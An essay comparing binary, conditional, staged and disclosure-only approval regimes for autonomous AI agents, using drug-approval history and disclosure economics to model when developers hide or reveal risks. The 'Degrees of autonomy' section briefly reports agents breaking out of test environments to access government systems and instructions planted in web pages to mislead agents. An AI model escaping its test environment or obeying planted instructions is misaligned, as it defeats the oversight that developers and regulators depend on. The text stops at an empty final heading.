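# Binary, staged and conditional approval of autonomous AI, and what each does to risk disclosure

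## Ways to authorise a risky product, and what only its maker knows

Governments decide whether, and on what terms, many risky products may reach the public. In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's approval to sell a new drug or put a new design of airliner into service, but not to sell a toaster. For most of the short history of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, developers have decided for themselves whether to release them. Lawmakers in several countries are now working out what permission, if any, such models should need. The question is hardest for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and use tools with little human direction.

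A regulator knows less about a product than its developer does. The developer built it, ran the tests and saw the bad results, while the regulator sees only the file that the developer sends. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it is severe in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they sell.

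A regulator may not know that those in-house systems exist. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the regulator can demand information only from a company that the law covers, but needs information such as the computing power used in training to determine whether the law covers it. Britain has instead relied on companies agreeing to share models with its AI Security Institute for testing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that such voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

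### Five regimes

Systems of permission differ in what the developer must show before release, how broad the first permission is, what the developer must do afterwards, and how it can lose the permission.

| Regime | Evidence before release | First permission | Duties afterwards | Loss of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary gate | Full proof that the product meets the standard | Free use within the approved purpose | Mainly reports of harm | Withdrawal or recall |
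| Conditional approval | Incomplete proof | Often as wide as under a binary gate | Named evidence by a set date | Missing or disappointing evidence, as well as harm |
| Staged approval | Enough for a small first step | Few users, places or powers | Data from each step before the next | A halt, or a return to an earlier step |
| Self-certification with recall | The maker's own declaration | The whole market | Reports of defects | Recall |
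| Disclosure without approval | A published account of risks and tests | The whole market | Updates and incident reports | No permission to lose, only penalties for breaking the disclosure rules |

Standard drug approval is the usual example of binary approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. A drug's maker runs laboratory studies, then several phases of trials with thousands of patients, and then submits an application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has six to ten months to respond, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. "Binary" simplifies a little, since both agencies continue to monitor what they have approved. This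 is called post-market surveillance, and it means collecting reports and data on a product after its release, with the power to restrict or recall it.

Conditional approval lets a product reach the market sooner. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) cites accelerated drug approval in the United States and similar routes in the European Union, Singapore and Japan. Patients get the drug while the company still has to complete a confirmatory study to test whether the expected benefit is real.

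Staged approval keeps exposure to a product small at first and expands it as the evidence improves. A driverless car company may start with a human at the wheel, then test with the seat empty, and only later carry paying passengers. Some regulators also run "sandboxes", such as the AI Airlock of the British medicines agency, in which developers try out a product under constraints and meet lighter requirements in return. Conditional approval also begins before all the evidence is in, but a conditionally approved drug can go to every patient with the disease while the evidence is still thin.

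American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if a defect turns up. Some systems that require approval before release also rely partly on self-certification. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, note that since 2005 the American system has delegated the testing and certification of many aircraft elements to the industry. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force recalls effectively controls release. That seems too strong, because a recall comes after people have been exposed to the danger, and only if the regulator has found out about it.

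California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires disclosure for frontier AI, but not approval. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of the bill, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model, but no official has to agree with them. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which called it "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, and government bodies check the claims.

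### Three meanings of honest disclosure

People who want AI developers to be honest about risk may want them to tell the regulator about dangers, to tell the public, or to look for dangers in the first place. Both kinds of disclosure depend on looking, because a developer can only report the dangers it knows about.

A company might give the regulator a frightening test result in confidence and still fight to keep it from the public, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack is also useful to attackers. Aviation depends on this separation between confidential and public disclosure. The FAA shields applicants' designs and test data from freedom-of-information requests, and *Certified Safe* regards such protection as essential to any approval scheme.

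In California, by contrast, the public gets the summaries for each new model, and the state's Office of Emergency Services gets a separate summary, by default every three months, of catastrophic risks from internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models inside the company). The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, but in its own files, so regulators don't automatically see the redacted passages either.

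The best-known disaster in American drug regulation began with a company that didn't look for risks. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sent out 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug, mainly for children with strep throat. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had approved the product on flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, when an American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. Massengill had no alarming toxicity result to conceal because it had never run the test. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

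Firms today can also choose not to look for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) stress in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that investigating harm takes staff and money away from building the product, and they cite a 2024 finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research into responsible AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation can make this worse. If legal duties begin only once a model shows a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to investigate, analyse or disclose such properties. Economists have modelled when firms benefit from ignorance. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020), for instance, the firm chooses how much to investigate, and the regulator learns something of what the firm found only if damage occurs.

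Disclosure laws are weak on this point. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The law does ban materially false statements, but a developer that ran few tests can truthfully report few findings. Binary approval does better, because the regulator can reject an application that lacks a toxicity study. The developer still writes the application, though. *Certified Safe* supports approval for AI, partly because firms would have to share safety information to get it, but lists fraudulent test data among the main problems of enforcement.

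### Degrees of autonomy

An AI system's autonomy depends on how long a task it can carry out alone, which tools it can use, what it is permitted to do with them, and how often a human checks its work. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send has little autonomy by any of these measures. The same model with access to the mailbox, a payment card and a week to work is a different product, even though its parameters are unchanged.

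Researchers have proposed several scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first, the user is an operator who plans the work and asks the agent to do parts of it. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs a sign-off. At the fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open how to stop approvers from losing focus and approving everything. This is a serious gap for regulators because human sign-off is an obvious condition to attach to a permit.

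An agent's ability and its permissions can also change separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the autonomy an agent is allowed to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept for it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels of permission: observing only (A0), making proposals (A1), acting after human approval (A2), acting alone within set limits (A3), and delegating some of its authority to subordinates (A4). So approving a model does not settle how autonomous it will be. A customer might move it from A2 to A3 by changing a setting long after the regulator has finished its review.

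A drug approval covers a particular substance for a particular use, whereas a release decision on an agent covers whatever it does with its tools when given a task, which nobody can list in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a drug, once shipped, does not normally become riskier because of something its maker does next. An AI system in wide use constantly faces new attacks, including instructions planted in web pages to mislead agents that read them. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a drug-style regime would suit frontier AI if copied unchanged, partly because the product is hard to define.

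Testing before release reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Agents have also broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an assessment at a single point in time soon goes out of date, because developers keep building models into more autonomous products. A developer could therefore tell the regulator everything it knows on release day and still not mention a problem that appears later, so much of the important disclosure about agents has to come after release.

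### Two ways to get approval wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying or refusing a good one. In the 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide, which proved to cause birth defects, and most of the harm occurred in other countries that had allowed it. As examples of wrongly refusing a good product, Figueroa and colleagues cite the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners and bans on genetically modified organisms, where regulators acted although evidence of harm from other jurisdictions was limited. Those cases are easier to dispute, as mistaken refusals typically are. People who die because a cure was delayed die of a disease they already had, so they are harder to recognise as victims than people injured by a harmful product.

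Henry and colleagues model the trade-off. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product is good for society. Testing before release moves *q* up or down. An ideal planner abandons the product if *q* falls below a cutoff *s* and releases it once *q* reaches a higher cutoff *S*. After release, the planner keeps learning from the product's use and withdraws it if *q* falls to a third cutoff, *z*. Raising *S* keeps out more harmful products but delays good ones.

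A regulator that decides only once can adjust little besides *S*, so for a given quality of evidence it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Conditional approval lowers *S* and relies heavily on *z*. Staged approval exposes fewer people while *q* is still uncertain, so a wrong admission does less harm. Waiting times vary widely. Henry and colleagues cite an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to approval for drugs and three to seven for medical devices. The Boeing 737 MAX was approved after less than two years of tests, and regulators around the world later grounded it after two fatal crashes.

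Relying on withdrawal makes sense only where withdrawal works. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harm shows only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. Some AI releases are almost impossible to undo. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, so a regulator that changes its mind can recall very little.

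The developer holds much of the evidence that would change *q* before release. The regulator may admit a product it would have refused if the developer hides a bad result. If the regulator suspects everyone of hiding bad results, it will ask everyone for more proof, so concealment by others adds months or years of testing for an honest developer with a good product.

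## When a developer gains by revealing a risk

When a regulator suspects every developer of hiding bad results, those with good results have a reason to disclose them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under strict conditions, this motive spreads from developers of the safest products to those of the most dangerous, until no developer gains by staying silent. Those conditions often don't hold. A developer with bad results may be able to pretend it never ran the tests, and some developers do better by not running them.

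### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". They conclude that a box with no label is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

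Economists call this unravelling. Suppose developers' products have risk scores from 1 (safe) to 4 (dangerous), all equally common, and every developer knows its own score. If they all keep quiet, the regulator assumes the average, 2.5, so developers with a 1 or a 2 gain by proving their scores. The average among the remaining developers is then 3.5, so those with a 3 now gain by proving theirs too. Only developers with a 4 stay silent, and the regulator can infer their score from their silence.

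Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) generalises the argument to "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses what data to show a decision-maker. One of its examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision-maker's best approach is "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is full disclosure.

"Full" disclosure here means only that the party conceals nothing that would change the decision. Under a binary gate, that can require little disclosure. If the regulator admits products with a risk score of 1 or 2 and refuses the rest, a developer whose product scores 3 is refused whether or not it explains the danger. If the regulator also offers a limited release to products that score 3, their developers have a reason to reveal the risk, to distinguish their products from those that score 4. Permission in several grades should therefore bring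 out more detail than a single yes or no.

Both papers assume that the audience can check the seller's claims and that disclosure costs nothing. They also assume that the seller knows the truth and that the audience knows this. Milgrom notes that this is a lot to assume, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The audience also needs time to read. Milgrom models a seller who has *N* pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only *k* of them. The seller reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one shown. A small agency that receives selected results from thousands of tests of an AI model is in much the same position as the buyer. It can discount the results it sees, but it doesn't learn what the others showed.

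Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing and may do harm. If buyers can sue over any material fact that a seller left out, sellers will protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers can't find what matters. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion, because unravelling fails when disclosure is costly. Grossman also accepted that a legal duty to disclose appears useful when buyers have no idea what to ask. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a similar problem, in which a firm is less likely to disclose a bad side effect when more consumers are unaware that the product might have one. With a new technology, the regulator may not know about the risk either.

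Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove quality in advance offer a warranty instead. Buyers can't inspect a car's construction, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but in a large enough disaster it could pay only up to the value of its assets.

### When nobody knows who has looked

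Managers sometimes withhold information even when releasing it would not change their firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why. The standard explanation in later models is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have any information. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, makes the same assumption about a seller who, with some probability, privately receives an estimate of an asset's value and otherwise receives nothing. A seller who has received nothing can't prove it, so a seller with bad news can keep quiet and look the same.

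In the illustration with risk scores, suppose that half of all developers have never tested their products and so don't know their scores. Their average score is 2.5, and they stay silent because they have nothing to report. If developers who know they have a 3 or a 4 also stay silent, the average score of the silent group is about 2.8. Since that is better than 3, a developer with a 3 now prefers silence, and unravelling stops halfway.

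Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe firms that stay silent about a high risk as riding "on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own risk. As a result, consumers think the ignorant firms' products are riskier than they are on average.

The more common testing is, the harder it is for a developer to hide a bad result by staying silent. If nine developers in ten have tested, a silent group made up of the untested and those with a 4 averages about 3.5, so a developer with a 3 discloses again. Dye's model has the same property: the more likely a seller is to have information, the fewer kinds of bad news the seller can hide. A regulator can therefore make silence more informative by finding out which tests each developer has run, even without seeing any more results.

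In Dye's model, raising the penalty for hiding bad news can make sellers disclose less. A buyer who discovers the concealment receives damages in proportion to the overpayment. Buyers expect this compensation, so they pay more for an asset about which the seller has said nothing, and silence becomes more profitable. A higher chance of detection has the same effect.

The result holds only if the buyers receive the damages and the expected penalty stays below the seller's gain from hiding. A fine paid to the government does not make silence more valuable to buyers. In the same model, such a fine would change the seller's choice only if the expected fine exceeded the gain from hiding. A regulator that fines developers too little may therefore not make them any more honest.

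### What honesty costs: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has found a serious risk that nobody else knows about. Full release is worth *V* = 100 to it. If the developer hides the risk, the risk becomes known anyway with probability *q* = 1/4, through an accident, a leak or an outside researcher. Discovery costs the developer a total of *F*, including fines, lawsuits and lost sales. The developer cares only about its average payoff.

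If regulators refuse approval whenever a developer discloses the risk, the developer gets nothing by disclosing it and expects *V* − *qF* by hiding it. Hiding the risk is therefore profitable on average unless *F* is at least *V*/*q* = 400, four times the value of the product.

Now suppose the regulator responds to disclosure by allowing a limited release worth 40. Hiding the risk then gains the developer only the other 60, so *F* need be only 60 ÷ 1/4 = 240. If the regulator also monitors products after release, and this raises *q* to 1/2, the required *F* falls to 120.

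| Response to disclosure | What hiding the risk gains | *F* needed if *q* = 1/4 | *F* needed if *q* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Limited release worth 40 | 60 | 240 | 120 |
| Full release after a delay that costs 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The option in the last row burdens the regulator least, but it suits only risks that the developer can fix during the delay. A developer that expects to be refused approval over a fixable problem has the same reason to hide it as one whose product can't be fixed. Disclosure therefore depends largely on whether the developer believes beforehand that the regulator will keep its promise of a milder response.

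Staging reduces the temptation to hide a risk before release, but the temptation returns at the first expansion. Suppose a developer already has the limited release and hopes to expand, and an incident occurs that only its own staff have seen. If reporting it would freeze the permit where it is, hiding it protects the remaining 60, and with *q* at 1/4 the developer will again be honest only if it fears a loss of at least 240. The driverless-taxi company Cruise had to decide how much to tell regulators about a crash while operating under permits of this kind.

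Adding steps makes the temptation recur more often, though it may be smaller each time. If successive permits are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100, a freeze costs the developer 60 at the first level, 40 at the second and 20 at the third, so *F* must be 240, 160 and 80 respectively. If a report instead cancels the permit, a developer at the third level stands to lose the 80 it has as well as the 20 it hopes to gain, and *F* must again be 400. Freezing a permit harms an honest developer less than cancelling it, but some incidents show that the product should not be in use at all.

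Binary approval doesn't remove the incentive to hide harm, because a developer may learn of harm after approval and fear a recall. But that developer already has full permission, whereas one under staged approval knows that the regulator will use its incident record to decide whether to expand its permission. Under either system, reduced penalties for self-reporting can limit what a developer loses by disclosing harm.

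The example leaves out reputation, conscience and staff who refuse to keep quiet. It also treats *q* as fixed, although a developer that hides a risk may work to keep *q* low. A small first release may also lower *q*, because fewer users will come across the problem.

### Choosing not to test

The published version of Dye's paper, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by learning nothing. The example can show how attractive ignorance is.

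Before a developer knows about the risk, it must decide whether to test for it. There is a one-in-five chance that the product has the risk, and a test that costs 2 would show whether it does. The penalty *F* applies only to knowing concealment and is high enough that any developer that finds the risk discloses it. A developer that skips the test releases the product and gets 100. If disclosure means refusal, a developer that runs the test gets 100 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 78 after the cost of the test. With the limited release as a fallback, the average rises to 86, which is still less than the developer gets by skipping the test.

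Limiting the release of untested products encourages the developer to test. If those products also get only the release worth 40, the developer compares 86 with 40 and runs the test. Raising *F* doesn't help, because a developer that never knew about the risk never pays *F*.

Making a developer liable for a risk whether or not it knew about it can also encourage testing. An untested product has the risk with probability 1/5, and the risk comes to light with probability 1/4, so a developer that would have to pay *L* expects to pay *L*/20. If the limited release is safe enough to cause no liability, testing is worthwhile for the developer once *L* reaches 280, which is the 240 needed for honesty plus 40 to cover the cost of the test.

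The required payment is larger for rarer risks. If only one product in fifty has the risk and the test costs the same, *L* must be 640. Penalties alone are therefore a weak way to get developers to look for unlikely disasters, especially when the required payment is more than the developer has.

Polinsky and Shavell study this choice in a fuller model. Each firm can pay to learn the expected harm from its product, at a cost that differs between firms. Firms reveal low risks and keep quiet about high ones if disclosure is voluntary, but must reveal whatever they learn if it is mandatory. More firms investigate under voluntary disclosure because they can keep bad news to themselves. They also have more to lose by not investigating, because consumers suspect a firm that reveals nothing of hiding a high risk.

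Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information that firms have, while voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to gather it. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either can be better for society, but they found no simple rule for telling which. In their model, the benefit of voluntary disclosure is that firms discover and announce more *good* news. The additional bad news stays hidden from consumers, and firms in the model can't use it to make their products safer. A regulator looking for dangers would gain little from the extra discoveries. In practice, a developer that finds a flaw in private might fix it, which is a better argument for leaving developers some privacy than anything in the model.

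Other models differ on how much investigation is socially desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives excessive incentives to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some information in that model is foreknowledge, which helps its owner without making the thing for sale more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that mandatory disclosure loses its advantage when owners already know more than buyers before investigating, as AI developers presumably do. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* finds that incentives to investigate can be too weak even under voluntary disclosure if the investigating party lacks full bargaining power.

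All this assumes that regulators can't just order the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would have no drawback if regulators could order them perfectly. Real rules fall well short of that. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and needn't test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. If regulators leave such gaps in the rules for bicycles and mattresses, they will leave larger ones in the rules for AI agents, and developers will decide which risks to look for where no test is required.

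The kind of liability also matters. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take the required care, so they never pay and have the same reasons to avoid information as before. Under strict liability, firms pay for harm however careful they were, so knowing the true risk helps them set the right price. Because consumers expect full compensation, they don't need the information, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent. Full compensation is implausible for deaths or for harm too large for any company to pay for.

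### Models of approval and withdrawal

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how long a firm will continue its research, whereas the models so far cover what a firm will reveal about its results. The firm pays for research in order to persuade a regulator to approve a product, and earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. Like the ideal planner described earlier, it continues its research between a lower and an upper cutoff, but here the firm decides when to give up.

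A regulator that had to decide at once would approve at the point where expected benefit equals expected harm. If a good product brought a benefit of 1 and a bad one did harm of 4, for example, that point would be an 80% chance that the product is good. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

- The firm may apply only once, and the regulator must decide on the evidence it has. The firm stops its research as soon as it reaches the break-even point.
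- The regulator can send the firm back for more research. It asks for more than the break-even point because it doesn't pay for the research.
- The regulator commits to a standard before research begins.

A stricter standard makes a firm give up sooner after poor early results, because it must spend more for the same reward. A regulator that decides case by case can't avoid this, since the firm expects it to keep asking for more evidence. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, firms continue research they would otherwise have abandoned, and both they and the regulator gain.

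If research were free and nobody minded waiting, commitment by the regulator would produce no errors, while the single application would let too many harmful products through. Costs and delay largely reverse this ranking. When research is expensive enough, society does better if the firm has more control, because fewer good products are lost and approval comes sooner. This result is hard to apply to AI models that might cause a catastrophe, because it depends on the cost of research, which could be small next to the harm, and because the analysis assumes approval is irreversible.

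The model also rules out concealment, because everyone sees the results. Henry and Ottaviani say the outcome would be the same if only the firm saw them, provided the firm could prove its findings and the regulator could observe how long the research lasted. A regulator that knows a developer tested for six months, but receives results for only four, can assume the worst about the other two. Knowing the amount of testing therefore restores unravelling, the process by which developers disclose their results because silence is taken as bad news, which fails when nobody knows which developers have tested.

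Firms in this model start out knowing no more than the regulator, whereas Carpenter and Ting (2007) assumed that they know more. According to Henry and Ottaviani's summary, that work analyses how a firm with private information about its product's quality can signal that quality through when it submits the product. The regulator's errors then depend on the applicant's timing as well as the approval standard. For instance, a developer that expects its next tests to go badly has a reason to apply before running them.

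Henry and colleagues extend the analysis to the period after release. Without regulation, the firm in their model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same income from a bad product as from a good one. Governments can change this by making the firm pay for as long as a harmful product is on the market, ordering the product's withdrawal when the evidence becomes bad enough, or controlling both approval and withdrawal.

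The best mix of liability and approval standards depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the firm captures the whole benefit, making it liable for the full damage is enough to produce the ideal result. If others benefit too, as with a vaccine, full liability discourages useful products. When these outside benefits are modest, the best policy in the model is to set ideal standards of approval and withdrawal and add some liability to stop firms from persisting with research on poor products. When they are large, the best policy is no liability and more lenient standards.

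The threat of withdrawal can also affect testing before release. If liability and a withdrawal rule would each take a product off the market at the same point, the withdrawal rule costs the firm less and so gives it more reason to keep researching. If research is cheap, the firm also releases later, because entering with stronger evidence delays a possible withdrawal order. This favours regimes with a credible power of recall, including staged and conditional approval.

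But this model, too, assumes that the evidence is public both before and after release. When the developer controls the incident reports, a threat to withdraw the product also gives the developer a reason to withhold them, as in the frozen permit example. Ottaviani and Wickelgren, who study when a regulator should commit not to reconsider a decision, do allow for private information. They find that the case for later review is stronger if the firm can signal what it knows. A developer that is confident in its product has less to fear from a second review, so its willingness to accept one may be evidence of that confidence.

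American courts and lawyers have disagreed about whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favor of such protection for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it ruled 6–3 that the FDA's approval of a drug's marketing and labelling doesn't protect the maker from product liability suits under state law. According to Henry and colleagues, supporters of protection argued that liability would reduce innovation, while opponents argued that liability would make companies disclose information and withdraw harmful drugs sooner.

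Their own model justifies protection only where the outside benefits are large. It can't settle the argument about disclosure, because its firms have no information to withhold. Polinsky and Shavell give the opponents some support. If users can reduce the danger by taking precautions, and can't claim compensation when they don't, a strictly liable firm gains by revealing even bad news, because it would otherwise pay for accidents that a warning would have prevented.

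## Standard drug approval as a single decision before sale

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States deals with the FDA for years before the agency makes its yes-or-no decision. By then the company has given the FDA a good deal of evidence against the drug, including trials in which it did no better than a placebo, while doctors, patients and investors have often learned much less.

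### From the first trial to the decision

The FDA gets involved before the first volunteer takes the drug. Turner (2004), a former FDA reviewer of psychiatric drugs, describes the process in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*. The company must file a protocol with the agency before running any American trial that it means to use to support an application for approval. The protocol states who will take part, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. The first protocol is part of an investigational new drug application, in effect a request for permission to test the drug on people. Later protocols are filed as amendments to that application.

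Phase I trials usually give the drug to a small group of healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. The company then submits a new drug application, which must include the results of every Phase II and Phase III trial, whether or not they favour the drug.

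FDA staff first take up to 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency refused 98 of 2,475 applications at this stage between 2008 and 2017. It sent 103 letters explaining why, because a few applications failed twice. Of these letters, 38 cited gaps in the safety evidence, and 27 noted that the company had ignored the agency's earlier advice. Four applicants insisted on a full review anyway, and none won approval. Those that fixed their applications took a median of six months to resubmit. Leaving something out therefore delays an application and seldom gets past the reviewers, at least when they know what the file should contain.

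If the application is complete, a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and other specialists each write a review. They often redo the company's calculations from the raw data, using the methods the protocol fixed in advance. Turner gives the example of a slow-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine. A journal article reported that it succeeded in three well-designed studies of panic disorder, but the FDA's statistician found only one of them strongly positive. In another, the drug failed on the main analysis named in the protocol (*p* = 0.38, where researchers conventionally require less than 0.05) and passed only on a secondary one (*p* = 0.039). In the third, it failed on both.

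The agency then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which is a refusal with reasons. According to the FDA, most of these letters concern safety, efficacy, manufacturing or whether one version of a drug acts in the body like another. The agency may also recommend fixes. The company can try again, so the process resembles the version of Henry and Ottaviani's model where the regulator keeps sending the firm back for more research.

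### Why the FDA receives the bad results

A company can't market a drug to doctors until the FDA approves it, and it would sell almost none of the drug without them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls this control over market entry the agency's "big stick" and contrasts it with the fines that large technology companies budget for. It also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until there was an agency to make companies find out.

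But the same threat gives a company a strong motive to leave out its failures. According to Turner, the FDA prevents this by learning of each trial before anyone knows the result. A company then can't hide a failed trial, or quietly replace the measure on which its drug failed with one on which it succeeded. Sellers in Dye's model can hide bad news by staying silent, but a drug company can't, because the FDA knows which trials it has run and counts a missing result against the drug.

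The agency knows only about research connected with an application. Turner lists several kinds of trial that it may never see, including foreign trials of drugs that the company doesn't plan to sell in America and many studies that companies fund but outside researchers initiate. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden data on the safety and effectiveness of antidepressants in depressed children. Turner thought the company might never have applied for approval of its antidepressant paroxetine for that use.

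This gap would be wider for a general-purpose AI model. The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could list all the possible harms of such a model in advance, and thinks FDA-style review would work better for specific applications.

### What doctors could read

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Turner and others compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) restates the results and adds four newer drugs. The FDA had judged about half of the 74 trials of the original 12 drugs positive, and nearly all of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the 37 others, only four were published in agreement with the FDA's conclusion. Companies left most of the rest unpublished, and some were published with an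 emphasis on a favourable result.

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought antidepressants worked better than they did. For the older drugs, the average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary) in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication inflated the apparent benefit by about a third. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, companies had published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) but left 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials unpublished.

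The record for the newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, was better. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others. Six of the remaining eight were never published, and five of those tested the same drug, vilazodone. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The sample had only four drugs, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement, and it does not cover drugs approved since 2013.

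Both comparisons measure only how well drugs work and leave out the harm they do. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier work on the older antidepressants, which found that journals often reported serious side effects incompletely and in ways that conflicted with the FDA's information.

### Registering trials for everyone to see

If advance notice of trials gives the FDA an honest record, it might do the same for the public. Companies and universities can list their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine, before they know the results. Readers can then suspect disappointing results when a completed trial has none posted, and can check whether researchers later changed what they were measuring.

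The database opened in 2000, and many companies at first ignored it. Turner cites a study of 127 company-sponsored cancer trials that should have been registered, which found that only 48% were. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered beforehand, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. The journals had leverage because researchers need them, much as drug companies need the FDA. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post basic results.

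Sponsors often fail to post trial results as the law requires. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* cites earlier research that found about 60% of the trials covered by the law miss the deadline, and fewer than half of industry-sponsored trials fully comply. Its own search found results for only 572 of 1,863 trials of antibody drugs in children, though the law didn't require results from all of them. By about 2021, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. Turner and colleagues report that it had not collected them, apparently for lack of political will.

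The same company may therefore report a failed trial fully to the FDA and late, or never, to the public database. It can lose an approval by withholding a trial from the FDA, but companies have rarely faced consequences for leaving one out of the database. Turner and colleagues would prefer journals to decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its outcome. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

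### What investors heard about refusals

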